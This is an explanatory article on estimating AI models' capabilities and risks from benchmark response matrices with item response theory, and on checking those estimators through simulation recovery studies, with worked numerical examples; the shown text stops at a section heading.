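# Testing capability and risk estimates from AI evaluations against simulated data with known true values

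## From evaluation scores to estimates of something unobserved

An AI evaluation gives an AI model a set of questions, tasks or prompts and scores its responses. The result is a count, such as 430 correct answers out of 500 or 3 harmful replies to 200 malicious requests. Developers and regulators usually want to know something more general, such as how good the AI model is at mathematics or hacking, or how often it will do harm once people use it. Nobody observes these quantities directly, so evaluators increasingly estimate them with latent-trait models, which are statistical models that use a hidden number for each AI model to account for its successes and failures. The best-known family is item response theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed for school and psychological tests, largely in the 1960s.

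An evaluator cannot check an estimate of an AI model's capability or risk against the true value, because the true value is unobserved. But the evaluator can invent AI models with chosen true values, simulate their evaluation results, run the estimation method on those results, and check whether it returns the chosen values. This test is called a recovery study. Understanding which errors it can detect requires knowing how a latent-trait model turns scores into estimates and what the evaluator assumes in using one.

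### The response matrix

A response matrix is a table of evaluation results with one row per AI model and one column per item, which is a scored question, task or prompt. Most entries are 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI, lists dozens of these matrices. The matrix for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, covers 48 models and 12,257 items. SWE-bench Verified, where the items are real software bugs to fix, has 134 models and 500 items, and the hacking benchmark CyBench has 8 models and 40 items. School tests usually have far more people than questions, and in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) doubt that the standard tools carry over to AI evaluation, partly because of this difference.

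In tests of agents, a row of the table often stands for an AI model together with its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and retry, so any number computed from the row describes the pair. Some cells are empty by design. The table for the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, for example, is 88.8% full because older AI models were never tested on the newer problems. Safety tests fit the same format, with attack prompts as columns and "safe" or "unsafe" in the cells.

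A percentage score averages an AI model's results over a set of test items, so it depends on the items as much as on the model. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese AI model DeepSeek V4 Pro and recorded 97% on one mathematics benchmark and 44% on a test of rewriting software in another programming language. The choice of benchmarks also changed how the model compared with US systems overall. It looked about level with US systems released two months before it on the benchmarks its developer had picked for its own report, but it performed like one released eight months before it on the suite CAISI had committed to in advance.

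An average score is also little help in predicting the result on a single item. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can tell from this score whether the system will solve a given AIME problem, even one known to be very easy.

### The two-parameter model

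Item response theory splits the row average into a part that belongs to the AI model and a part that belongs to the items. Each AI model gets one number, its ability θ (theta). Each item gets two: a difficulty b, which is its location on the ability scale, and a discrimination a, which is how sharply success rises with ability around that location. The two-parameter model then gives the chance of success as

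P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The function on the right is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1. Suppose an item has a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, and an AI model has θ = 1. Then a(θ − b) = 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.75)), about 0.68. At θ = 0.5, where ability equals difficulty, the chance is exactly one half for any discrimination a.

Papers scale the discrimination parameter *a* differently, so published values may not be directly comparable. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, multiply *a* by 1.702 in their model, so the item above would have a discrimination of about 0.88 in their notation.

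The one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model, is the special case in which every item has a discrimination of 1, so the chance of a correct answer depends only on θ − b. CAISI uses this version, citing its simplicity and predictive performance, and fitted it to 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. This version is enough to show how a percentage score can change while ability stays the same. An AI model with θ = 1 has a 0.88 chance of answering an easy item with b = −1 correctly and a 0.27 chance on a hard one with b = 2. Its expected score is 76% on a benchmark with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, but 39% on one with 20 easy items and 80 hard ones, even though θ is still 1.

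When two AI models answer the same items and get the same number right, the one-parameter model always gives them the same ability. The two-parameter model need not. Here is a made-up test of five items whose difficulties and discriminations are already known:

| Item | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | AI model A | AI model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 | wrong | right |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | wrong | right |
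| 3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | right | right |
| 4 | 2.0 | −0.5 | right | wrong |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | right | wrong |
| Number right | | | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of a over items right | | | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Ability, one-parameter model | | | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ability, two-parameter model | | | 1.25 | −0.53 |

The abilities in the last two rows are the values of θ that make each column of results most probable. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, explains that in the one-parameter model the number of correct answers contains all the information the data provide about ability, while in the two-parameter model a count weighted by each item's discrimination does. A failed items 1 and 2, which even able AI models often fail, so those failures lower its estimated ability only a little. B's estimate falls more because it failed the two items that best separate strong models from weak ones.

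In this statistical model, difficulty plays no part in comparing two AI models on the same items, so A did not do better because it solved harder ones. An AI model that solved items 1, 3 and 4 and another that solved the harder 2, 3 and 5 both have a weighted count of 3.5, and both get an ability of 0.26. The comparison depends only on the discriminations of the solved items, which in practice are also estimates, and sometimes unreliable ones. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares discriminations for the knowledge benchmark MMLU across different language versions. The rank correlation between languages averages about 0.10, which is close to no agreement.

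### Each method assumes a theory of capability

The five items don't show whether A and B are equally good or A is well ahead. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that the answer depends on what the evaluator means by "capable", and that every scoring method assumes some meaning, even if no one states it. Reporting average accuracy amounts to using classical test theory, in which a score is a true score plus random error and all items are equally informative. In item response theory, ability is a parameter of a particular equation and is defined only by that equation. They also describe cognitive diagnostic models, in which capability is a list of separate skills and each item requires some of them, and a variant in which the skills depend on one another in a network.

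To show that the choice of method matters, they scored seven open-source AI models on eight language and reasoning tasks with all four methods. One model from the Qwen family had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower ability estimate on one of them, because that task had easier items. The two skill-based methods gave different scores for social reasoning from identical answers. The plain version could account for failures at recommending films only by lowering the social reasoning score. The network version could attribute some of those failures to an additional skill, world knowledge, so its social reasoning scores were markedly higher.

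The demonstration is small, and its rankings from accuracy and from item response theory mostly agreed. Someone who only wants to know which AI model is ahead may lose little by ignoring the argument. The argument matters when the size of a difference is important, or when a decision depends on whether an estimate is above a threshold. Jo and Wilson do not reject the reply that benchmarks are engineering tools, useful as long as they track progress. They answer that people later reuse the scores to make claims about progress or safety, and that those claims depend on the hidden assumptions.

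Although the two-parameter model defines ability only within an equation, it makes a prediction for every cell of the response matrix. One such prediction, noted in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), is that an AI model with higher ability has a better chance on every item. An AI model that beats another at mathematics but reliably loses to it at coding contradicts this prediction, so a single ability value θ for each cannot describe how both AI models perform.

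### Independent trials and local independence

The simplest error bar on a percentage comes from treating the items as independent and identically distributed trials, like repeated tosses of one coin. This assumes that every trial has the same chance of success ("identically distributed") and that the outcome of one trial carries no information about any other ("independent"). For 500 trials and a score of 80%, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500, or about 1.8 percentage points.

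The two-parameter model no longer assumes that every item has the same chance of success, because items differ in difficulty. It still makes a weaker assumption, called local independence: once ability is known, the result on one item doesn't help predict the result on another. The evaluator can therefore multiply probabilities along a row. The AI model with θ = 1 has a 0.68 chance on the item worked out above and a 0.73 chance on an item with a = 1 and b = 0, so its chance of solving both is 0.68 × 0.73, or about 0.50. If local independence doesn't hold, the likelihood used to estimate the abilities in the table is wrong.

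The columns of the response matrix can be correlated even when local independence holds. Suppose half of a group of AI models have ability −1 and the other half +1, and each model faces two items with a = 1 and b = 0. The weaker half succeed 27% of the time and the stronger half 73%, so each item has a 50% success rate over the whole group. But a model that solved one item has a 61% chance of solving the other, because its success makes it more likely to come from the stronger half. The correlation disappears within either half, where all models have the same ability, so differences in ability account for all of it.

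Items that have something in common besides the ability they measure can carry much less information than their number suggests. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the examples of several questions on one reading passage and of items that share a prompt template. An AI model that misreads the passage will miss all the questions about it, even if the evaluator asks each one in a fresh session so that the model has no memory of the others. Jo and Wilson see a similar problem in how people build benchmarks. Each question appears in only one wording, and the same few people or the same pipeline wrote all the wordings. An AI model that is sensitive to phrasing then makes errors in the same direction across many items, and these do not cancel the way random errors do.

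### A scale with no natural zero or unit

If we multiply every ability and every difficulty by 10, add 100, and divide every discrimination by 10, the AI model with θ = 1 now has an ability of 110, and its item has b = 105 and a = 0.15. The product a(θ − b) is still 0.75 and the chance of success is still 0.68. Takayama and Shimizu state the general rule that shifting and stretching the scale in this way changes no predicted probability, so no version can fit the data better than another. The evaluator therefore has to pick a zero and a unit, for instance by giving the tested AI models an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the one-parameter model, the common discrimination of 1 fixes the unit, so the evaluator only has to pick the zero.

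The research group Epoch AI calls the scale of its capability index arbitrary and sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an earlier scaling of the index put GPT-5 at 2.7. Neither number means anything alone, and it is also meaningless to call one AI model "twice as able" as another, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

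Differences in ability are better defined, but only within the chosen equation. In the one-parameter model, a given gap in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item, so CAISI can say that 200 points on its scale mean three times the odds of solving any task. In the two-parameter model, the factor depends on the item. One unit of ability multiplies the odds by 1.6 on an item with a = 0.5 and by 7.4 on an item with a = 2. The logistic curve is also a convention. When a = 1, it makes a rise in the probability of success from 27% to 50% worth one unit of ability and a rise from 50% to 88% worth two. According to the essay, curves of other shapes can fit benchmark data just as well and would space the AI models differently, but with only a minor effect on the broad picture.

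### Risk estimates

Here, a risk estimate is a probability inferred from evaluation scores, such as the probability that an AI model behaves harmfully when someone uses it. The estimate is based on an observed rate, which depends on the test items just as accuracy does. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 complied with few of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but refused none of 10 tasks that asked it to develop working exploits as an agent. Neither figure measures how often it assists attackers in real use. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes fitting latent-trait models to this kind of data, using 192 language models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks.

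A risk estimate may also be the probability that an AI model exceeds a danger threshold, such as the level of hacking skill at which a developer has promised extra safeguards. The security company Irregular treats converting raw results into capability levels as the first building block of a risk assessment. Suppose the threshold is θ = 2, the estimated ability is 1.2, and its standard error is 0.4. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the threshold is two standard errors away and the probability of exceeding it is about 2%. If the true uncertainty is twice as large because the items were not locally independent, the threshold is only one standard error away and the probability is 16%, about seven times as high, with the same ability estimate. Estimates for harms that a test never catches depend even more on assumptions.

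### What real results cannot show

An evaluator can partly check such numbers against real data. The evaluator can put the same item to an AI model many times and measure its success rate on that item as precisely as the budget allows, which is hardly possible with a person, who remembers the question. Poor fit can also reveal a bad statistical model or a bad item. Stanford AIMS Lab describes work by Truong and colleagues, who flagged items whose results did not fit the pattern that a one-parameter model requires. Human experts confirmed that up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious items were faulty.

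Good fit is much weaker evidence that an estimate is right. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter *Validity* gives an example in which a statistical model with two related abilities and one with a general ability plus some narrower ones produce exactly the same correlations between items. Both fit perfectly, but they contain different abilities to estimate. Stable rankings do not show that the estimates are right either, because a method that makes the same error every time also gives stable rankings. The chapter describes a hypothetical coding benchmark made of problems from a popular tutorial site. Rankings barely change between runs and the benchmark passes every internal check, but the top AI models are the ones that trained on the site, and the scores reflect memorised solutions.

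UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) puts Kimi K3, a new AI model, on the same chart of overall hacking ability as AI models with results from several benchmarks. The government evaluators gave Kimi K3 a wider interval because its position comes from a single benchmark of 41 exploit-writing tasks. Whether the interval is wide enough depends on whether exploit writing reflects the same ability as the other hacking tasks, and on whether the 41 tasks, all built on flaws in one piece of browser software, are independent given that ability. Nobody can check directly whether the interval contains Kimi K3's true ability, because that ability is unobserved. Evaluators can make this check with simulated AI models, because they choose those models' abilities beforehand.

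## How a recovery study is built and scored

Psychometricians ran recovery studies on school and psychological tests for decades before anyone fitted item response models to AI systems, and the procedure carries over almost unchanged. Harwell, Stone and colleagues (1996), in *Monte Carlo Studies in Item Response Theory*, treat it as an experiment like any other, except that a computer program generates the data. For an AI evaluation it has seven steps:

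1. State the target quantity, which is the exact quantity the estimate should equal.
2. Choose true abilities for the simulated AI models and true parameters for the items.
3. Simulate a response matrix from those values.
4. Fit the latent-trait model to the simulated matrix.
5. Put the estimates and the true values on a common scale.
6. Measure the error.
7. Repeat, with the same true values or with new ones, until chance no longer dominates the results.

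*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017) gives statisticians a checklist for the same decisions. It is called ADEMP, for aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands (target quantities), methods and performance measures. *Simulation Studies in Psychometrics* (2025) describes guidance for measurement specialists as scarce and counts the 1996 article among those whose software is now obsolete, though the article's design advice doesn't depend on the software.

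### One AI model and 100 identical items

A very small recovery study needs only one simulated AI model, with a true ability of θ = 0, and 100 items that all have discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0. Suppose the evaluator knows the item parameters and estimates only θ. Under the two-parameter model, this AI model has a 0.5 chance of success on every item. To simulate a response, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and records a success if the number is below 0.5. It draws a new number for each item, so local independence holds by construction.

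Suppose the simulated AI model gets 54 of the 100 items right. The ability estimate is the value that makes this result most probable. Because the items are identical, that is the ability that gives a 54% chance of success on each item, which is ln(0.54/0.46) = 0.16. The standard error depends on the information in the responses, which measures how precisely they determine ability. Each item contributes a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. That is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per item and 25 for the whole test, so the standard error is 1/√25 = 0.2. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −0.23 to 0.55. It contains the true value, and the estimate is off by 0.16.

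One dataset is weak evidence about a method. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* that correct code can produce an interval that misses the true value on an unlucky dataset, while faulty code can produce an interval wide enough to contain it. So the evaluator repeats the simulation, perhaps 1,000 times, and counts how often the interval contains 0.

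For this test we can also calculate the coverage exactly, without a simulation. The interval contains 0 whenever the AI model gets between 41 and 59 items right, which has a probability of 94.3%. The coverage can't be exactly 95% because the number right only takes whole values. The errors average zero, and their typical size is 0.20. A simulation with 1,000 repetitions would only approximate the coverage. Near 95%, its standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), about 0.7 percentage points, so any result from 93% to 96% would be unremarkable. The simulation couldn't distinguish 94.3% from 95%, but it would easily reveal a coverage of 85%.

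A case with a known answer is also a good test of the software. If a program reports 85% coverage here, it has a bug. Harwell's group similarly suggests testing estimation programs by supplying responses that fit the curve perfectly and checking whether the program returns the exact item parameters.

### What the estimate should equal

The score of 54% has no error if the target quantity is accuracy on these 100 responses, but it is four points too high if the target is the AI model's underlying chance of success on such items. A recovery study needs to specify its target because the same method can look perfect or poor depending on which quantity is used.

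Less obvious mismatches occur when items differ in difficulty. An AI model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item with a = 1 and b = 0. But if the benchmark's difficulties follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its expected accuracy over all the items is about 70%. Comparing an estimate of one with the true value of the other will show a bias of about three percentage points, even if both estimation methods are unbiased. Morris and colleagues describe the same problem in clinical trials, where two analyses give different average answers because they estimate different quantities. When the target isn't one of the chosen parameters, as with the 70% here, they suggest estimating its true value from one simulated dataset large enough to make random error negligible.

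### Where the true values come from

Most recovery studies draw the true values from convenient distributions. Takayama and Shimizu drew item parameters from uniform distributions, in which every value in a range is equally likely, and abilities from a bell curve. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) used bell curves for several parameters but took the sizes of AI model families (one to eight members) from real leaderboards. Using convenient distributions makes it easy to change one condition at a time, such as the number of AI models or the spread of their abilities.

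Researchers can also easily choose unrealistic values. Harwell's group reviewed 26 studies of parameter estimation published between 1981 and 1991, and 20 of them gave no evidence that their simulated abilities and item parameters were realistic. The structure of the simulated data can be unrealistic too. Hariri's *Simulating LLM Answers to Evaluation Datasets* explains how to simulate 20 AI models answering 30 questions 80 times each, with average success rates from 35% to 85%. The method draws a separate success probability for every pair of AI model and question, so a question that is hard for one AI model is no more likely to be hard for the others. Researchers can use such data to test whether average scores rank the AI models correctly, but the data contain no shared item difficulty for an item response model to recover.

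Evaluators can instead take the true values from real benchmarks. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) derived abilities from published leaderboard scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. It then simulated 500 trials for each pair of AI model and task and compared the resulting rankings with the true ranking. But published scores contain random error, which makes them more spread out than the abilities behind them. If true abilities have a standard deviation of 0.5 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3, the estimates have a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.58. An evaluator who uses these estimates as true values simulates AI models that are easier to tell apart than the real ones.

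The evaluator can also use the parameters fitted to the real data as the true values. The simulated datasets then have the same number of AI models and items as the real one, and similar success rates. This makes the test directly relevant to the published estimates, but partly circular. It measures how well the method would recover these values if the fitted model were exactly right. It can't reveal that the fitted model is wrong, because every simulated dataset follows that model. Testing for that requires data simulated from a different process.

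### Fits that fail

Some simulated datasets give no usable estimate. If the AI model in the 100-item test had a true ability of 4, it would get all 100 items right in 16% of repetitions. No finite ability makes a perfect score most probable, so the estimate is infinite or the software stops with an error. If the evaluator drops those repetitions, the remaining estimates average 3.96, and the bias looks negligible even though about one repetition in six gave no usable estimate. This problem can arise in real AI evaluations, where the best models often get nearly everything right.

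Morris and colleagues therefore treat the number of missing estimates as the first result to examine. They also suggest testing the whole procedure an analyst would follow, including what the analyst does when the first fit fails. For example, an evaluator who sees a perfect score might add harder items or use a penalty that keeps the estimate finite, and the study should include that step.

### A common scale

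The ability scale has no natural zero, so the software and the evaluator may use different ones, and the mismatch can look like an error. In dexterities' blog post *comparing parameter estimates from dexter* (2018), the estimated difficulties all seemed biased because dexter, a test-analysis program, reports difficulties relative to their average, while the true values were relative to the first item. The apparent bias disappeared once both used the average as zero.

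In the two-parameter model the unit is also arbitrary, so the evaluator may have to multiply the estimates by a factor u and add a constant v. Evaluators commonly choose u and v so that the estimated difficulties have the same mean and standard deviation as the true ones. They then apply the same u and v to the abilities and divide the discriminations by u, which leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Takayama and Shimizu avoid this adjustment by fixing the scale during the fit. When they study ability estimates, for instance, they require the abilities of a reference group of AI models to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

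The adjustment can remove real error if the evaluator matches the abilities by their own mean and standard deviation, separately from the items. Suppose a method gets all the difficulties right but makes every ability 0.5 too high. It predicts a 62% chance of success on items where the true chance is 50%, and this error has nothing to do with the choice of zero. Matching the average estimated ability to the average true ability hides the error, because it makes the average bias zero for any method. The software described in *Simulation-based checks of Rasch diagnostics* centres the estimates because the origin is arbitrary, and it therefore prints "NA" for bias next to the other measures of error.

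### Four measures of error

Bias is the average, over repetitions, of the estimate minus the true value. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error. Its square equals the squared bias plus the variance of the estimates, so it reflects both bias and random scatter. Rank correlation compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true values. It ranges from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), with 0 meaning no relation. Coverage is the share of simulated datasets in which the stated interval contains the true value.

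A method can do well on some of these and badly on others. Suppose half of a group of simulated AI models have a true ability of −1 and the other half have +1, and a correct method estimates each model's ability with a standard error of 0.2. The table compares this method with four faulty versions of it.

| Method | Average bias | RMSE | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.20 | 95% |
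| Adds 0.5 to every estimate | 0.50 | 0.54 | 29% |
| Adds 0.5 and triples the width of the intervals | 0.50 | 0.54 | over 99% |
| Halves every estimate and its standard error | 0 | 0.51 | under 1% |
| Halves the width of the intervals only | 0 | 0.20 | 67% |

All five methods put the AI models in the same order, so their rank correlations with the true values are identical. The method that halves every estimate has zero average bias because it makes the weaker AI models look 0.5 too strong and the stronger ones 0.5 too weak. If the evaluator matches means and standard deviations before comparing, the RMSE becomes 0.20 in every row.

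Morris and colleagues simulated a medical trial with a true treatment effect of −0.5 and analysed it with a model that made a wrong assumption about how risk changes over time. The estimates were biased towards zero by about 0.05, a tenth of the effect. Even so, 96% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value, because the standard errors were 11.5% too large and the wider intervals made up for the bias. Their tutorial also describes a two-stage method for analysing trials that had no bias even though almost none of its estimates were close to the true value, because half clustered above it and half below.

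Confidence intervals can also be wrong when the errors in the estimates are small. *BeliefScope* (2026), a method for measuring how language models revise their judgements in response to evidence and pressure, includes a check on three simulated profiles with three parameters each. Every estimate is within 0.04 of its true value, but four of the nine 95% intervals miss the true value. If the intervals were independent and had the stated coverage, four or more misses would happen less than once in a thousand such checks. Three of the misses are for the same parameter, which has a true value of 1 in every profile. Its estimates are 0.975, 0.967 and 0.971, so a small downward bias is a likely cause.

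Larger evaluations make this kind of failure worse, because the interval shrinks while the bias may stay the same. In the 100-item test, a constant bias of 0.1 would reduce coverage only from about 95% to 92%. With 2,500 such items, the standard error is 0.04, and the same bias reduces coverage to 29%. Evaluators therefore can't rely on good coverage in a small simulation when they apply a method to a large benchmark.

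Takayama and Shimizu also tested the width of their intervals by comparing the standard errors their method reports with the actual spread of its estimates over 100 simulated datasets. The two agreed closely, which is good evidence that the method measures its random error correctly. The comparison can't detect bias, because adding 0.5 to every estimate leaves the spread unchanged, so they report RMSE against the true values as well.

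### Language models as graders

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, ran a recovery study that took its true values from their own fit. They had 17 open-weight language models grade students' short answers to science questions from two datasets, SciEntsBank and Beetle. Each item is one student's answer, and a language model succeeds if it chooses the same one of five labels as a human expert. The researchers fitted a one-parameter model with a penalty that pulls all parameters towards zero, and they added a term for each pair of grader and question because several students answered the same question.

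They then treated the fitted values as the truth and used them to simulate a new table of answers graded right or wrong. They fitted the model to this table, rescaled the new estimates to have the same mean and standard deviation as the true values, and compared the two. They did this 10 times for each dataset.

| | Correlation, SciEntsBank | RMSE, SciEntsBank | Correlation, Beetle | RMSE, Beetle |
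|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader ability | 0.999 | 0.029 | 0.998 | 0.036 |
| Difficulty of grading an answer | 0.896 | 0.505 | 0.895 | 0.497 |

The correlations are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line and, like rank correlations, ignore any overall shift or stretch. They are good evidence that, if the fitted model is right, these datasets are large enough to put the 17 graders in nearly the correct order. Difficulties are much less certain than abilities, because each difficulty depends on only 17 right-or-wrong results, while each ability depends on a grader's results across the whole dataset.

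The RMSE figures add no evidence beyond the correlations, because the matching gives both sets of values the same mean and standard deviation. In that case, the RMSE equals SD × √(2(1 − r)), where SD is the shared standard deviation and r is the Pearson correlation. The 17 abilities the researchers list for SciEntsBank have a standard deviation of 0.56, so an RMSE of 0.029 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9986, which rounds to the 0.999 in the table.

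Rescaling the estimates to match the true standard deviation before the comparison also hides most of the penalty's effect, which is to pull difficulty estimates toward zero. Even if all 17 graders had a 50% chance of success on an answer, their results would supply only 17 × 0.25 = 4.25 units of information about its difficulty, and the penalty adds one more unit in favour of zero. The estimate would then cover roughly 4.25/5.25, or 81%, of the true distance from zero, and less for very easy or very hard answers. This compression makes hard answers look easier than they are. It is an error in a one-parameter model because the common discrimination of 1 already fixes the unit of difficulty.

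Cong and colleagues don't report bias or coverage, so their check can't support a claim about how far apart two graders are or an interval around a grader's ability. They also split the real data in half at random and fitted each half separately. Ability estimates from the two halves correlated at above 0.99, and difficulty estimates at about 0.79. The estimates are therefore reproducible on real gradings, but a method that makes the same error in both halves would also pass this test.

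### How many repetitions

Harwell's group recommends at least 25 repetitions for item response studies, which is more than the ten used here, and many more in difficult conditions. For an item with a discrimination of 3 and 250 simulated test takers, a study with 100 repetitions had a 29% chance of detecting that the shape of the ability distribution affects the estimates, and a study with 500 had a 92% chance. Of the 26 older studies the group reviewed, 16 had used a single simulated dataset per condition. With only one dataset, an evaluator can't separate bias from random scatter for any individual item.

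The number of repetitions needed depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. For coverage, it is C(1 − C) divided by the square of the acceptable standard error, where C is the expected coverage. Measuring coverage near 95% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.005² = 1,900 repetitions. For a single parameter, 100 repetitions give a standard error of 2.2 points. Ten give 6.9 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish 95% from 85%. Statisticians often skip this calculation too. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 medical-statistics articles with simulation studies, and 93 didn't mention the random error in their results. They also warn that careless use of the computer's random number generator can produce simulated datasets that share some random numbers, so 1,000 repetitions contain less information than 1,000 independent ones would.

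### Simulation-based calibration

Many item response models for AI evaluations are Bayesian. The evaluator starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown values before seeing any data. Fitting the model combines the prior with the responses to give a posterior, which is the distribution after seeing the data. The software usually returns the posterior as a list of random draws. Talts and colleagues developed simulation-based calibration to check whether those draws are correct.

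The evaluator draws a true ability from the prior, simulates responses from it, fits the model and takes, say, 99 draws from the posterior. The evaluator then counts how many of the 99 are below the true ability, which gives a rank from 0 to 99. If the simulation and the fitting software use the same model and the computation is accurate, the true value behaves like one more draw from the posterior, so all 100 ranks are equally likely. After many repetitions, a histogram of the ranks should be flat.

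When the rank histogram isn't flat, its shape indicates the fault. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value often lies outside all the draws, and ranks pile up at both ends. If the posteriors are too wide, ranks pile up in the middle. If the draws are too low, the true value ranks above most of them, and the histogram rises to the right. A flat histogram also implies correct coverage for intervals of every width, so 90% intervals, for example, contain the true value 90% of the time.

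This coverage is an average over the prior, and it can be lower at particular abilities. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the responses measure ability with a standard error of 0.5. The exact posterior passes the check, and its 95% intervals have 95% coverage overall. But coverage is 97% for an AI model with a true ability of 0 and only 88% for one with a true ability of 2, because the prior pulls the second model's estimate down towards the average. New frontier AI models are usually near the top of the scale, so an evaluator interested in them should also run repetitions with the true ability fixed at a high value.

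The usual version of the check also misses a program that ignores the responses and returns draws from the prior. Such a program passes perfectly because the true value also comes from the prior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem and proposes ranking a quantity that depends on the data as well as the ability, such as how probable each draw makes the simulated responses. The true ability usually makes them more probable than a random draw from the prior does, so the ranks are no longer uniform and the check detects the fault.

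Drawing the true values from the prior tests the software over every dataset the evaluator might have seen, including many unlike the real one. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, propose drawing them from the posterior for the real data instead. The evaluator simulates new responses from each draw, fits the model to the real and simulated responses together, and ranks the draw within the new posterior (*Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, 2025). This resembles the grading study's use of its own fitted parameters, but it covers the whole range of values that the data leave plausible, not only the best estimate.

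Both versions test the computation but not the model's assumptions. The histogram can be flat even if real AI models don't behave as the two-parameter model assumes. Modrák and colleagues recommend adding other checks that can detect this mismatch, such as simulating responses from the fitted model and comparing them with the real ones.

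## Few models and many questions: which estimation methods recover the truth

Even when the two-parameter model describes the data exactly, estimating its parameters accurately may require more AI models than anyone has tested. An evaluator can isolate this problem by simulating data in which local independence holds and every response follows the fitted equation. Any error in the estimates then comes from the fitting method or the size of the response matrix.

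### What the rows and columns determine

As in the study of language models as graders, how precisely we can estimate an item's parameters depends mainly on the number of AI models, and how precisely we can estimate a model's ability depends mainly on the number of items. A school test with 5,000 pupils and 50 questions gives precise estimates of the questions' parameters but only rough estimates of each pupil's ability. AI evaluations usually have few models and many items, so they tend to estimate abilities more precisely than item parameters.

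The table gives approximate standard errors for simulated data with the same dimensions as three real benchmarks. All items have a discrimination of 1, and both abilities and difficulties follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ability column is for an AI model with θ = 0, and the last two columns are for an item with b = 0.

| Benchmark with these dimensions | AI models | Items | Error in ability | Error in difficulty | Error in discrimination |
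|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyBench | 8 | 40 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 134 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48 | 12,257 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

On average, each AI model adds 0.207 units of information about an item's difficulty and 0.144 about its discrimination. The standard error of each estimate is one over the square root of the total information from all the models. With 48 AI models, a 95% interval for a discrimination of 1 runs from about 0.26 to 1.74, and adding items doesn't narrow it. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take about 174 AI models. These figures are optimistic because the item columns are calculated as if the abilities were known, and the ability column as if the items were.

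### Estimating abilities and items together

The most direct method, joint maximum likelihood, finds the abilities and item parameters that together make the observed responses most probable. It can give wrong estimates no matter how much data the evaluator collects, as an example with two AI models and the one-parameter model shows.

Suppose the true gap in ability between two AI models is 1. Items that both solve, or both fail, give no information about the gap, because a low enough or high enough difficulty explains them completely. The stronger AI model solves 73% of the items that exactly one of them solves. Joint maximum likelihood places the difficulty of each of these items halfway between the two abilities, because that makes the expected number of successes equal to the one observed. The stronger AI model's ability is then half the estimated gap above the item's difficulty. A 73%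 chance of success requires that half to be 1, so the estimated gap is 2, twice the true value.

Ten thousand more items would not help, because each one adds an unknown difficulty that must be estimated from only two responses. Statisticians call this the incidental-parameter problem. The bias shrinks as AI models are added. In a standard approximation for the one-parameter model, the estimates are stretched by a factor of N/(N − 1) for N AI models, an increase of 14% with eight AI models and 2% with 48. In the two-parameter model, setting the standard deviation of ability to 1 removes a uniform stretch from the abilities, but the estimated discriminations are then too large.

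The one-parameter model has an exact remedy, which is to compute the gap from the 73% alone, as ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, without estimating any difficulties. This does not work for the two-parameter model, because its weighted count depends on unknown discriminations.

*Variational Item Response Theory* (Wu, Davis and colleagues, 2020) compared joint maximum likelihood with other methods on simulated tests and found that joint maximum likelihood recovered abilities well. The paper measured recovery by the correlation between true and estimated ability. That correlation would be perfect in the two-model example even though the gap is doubled, so the result mainly supports using the method for rankings.

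### Four alternatives

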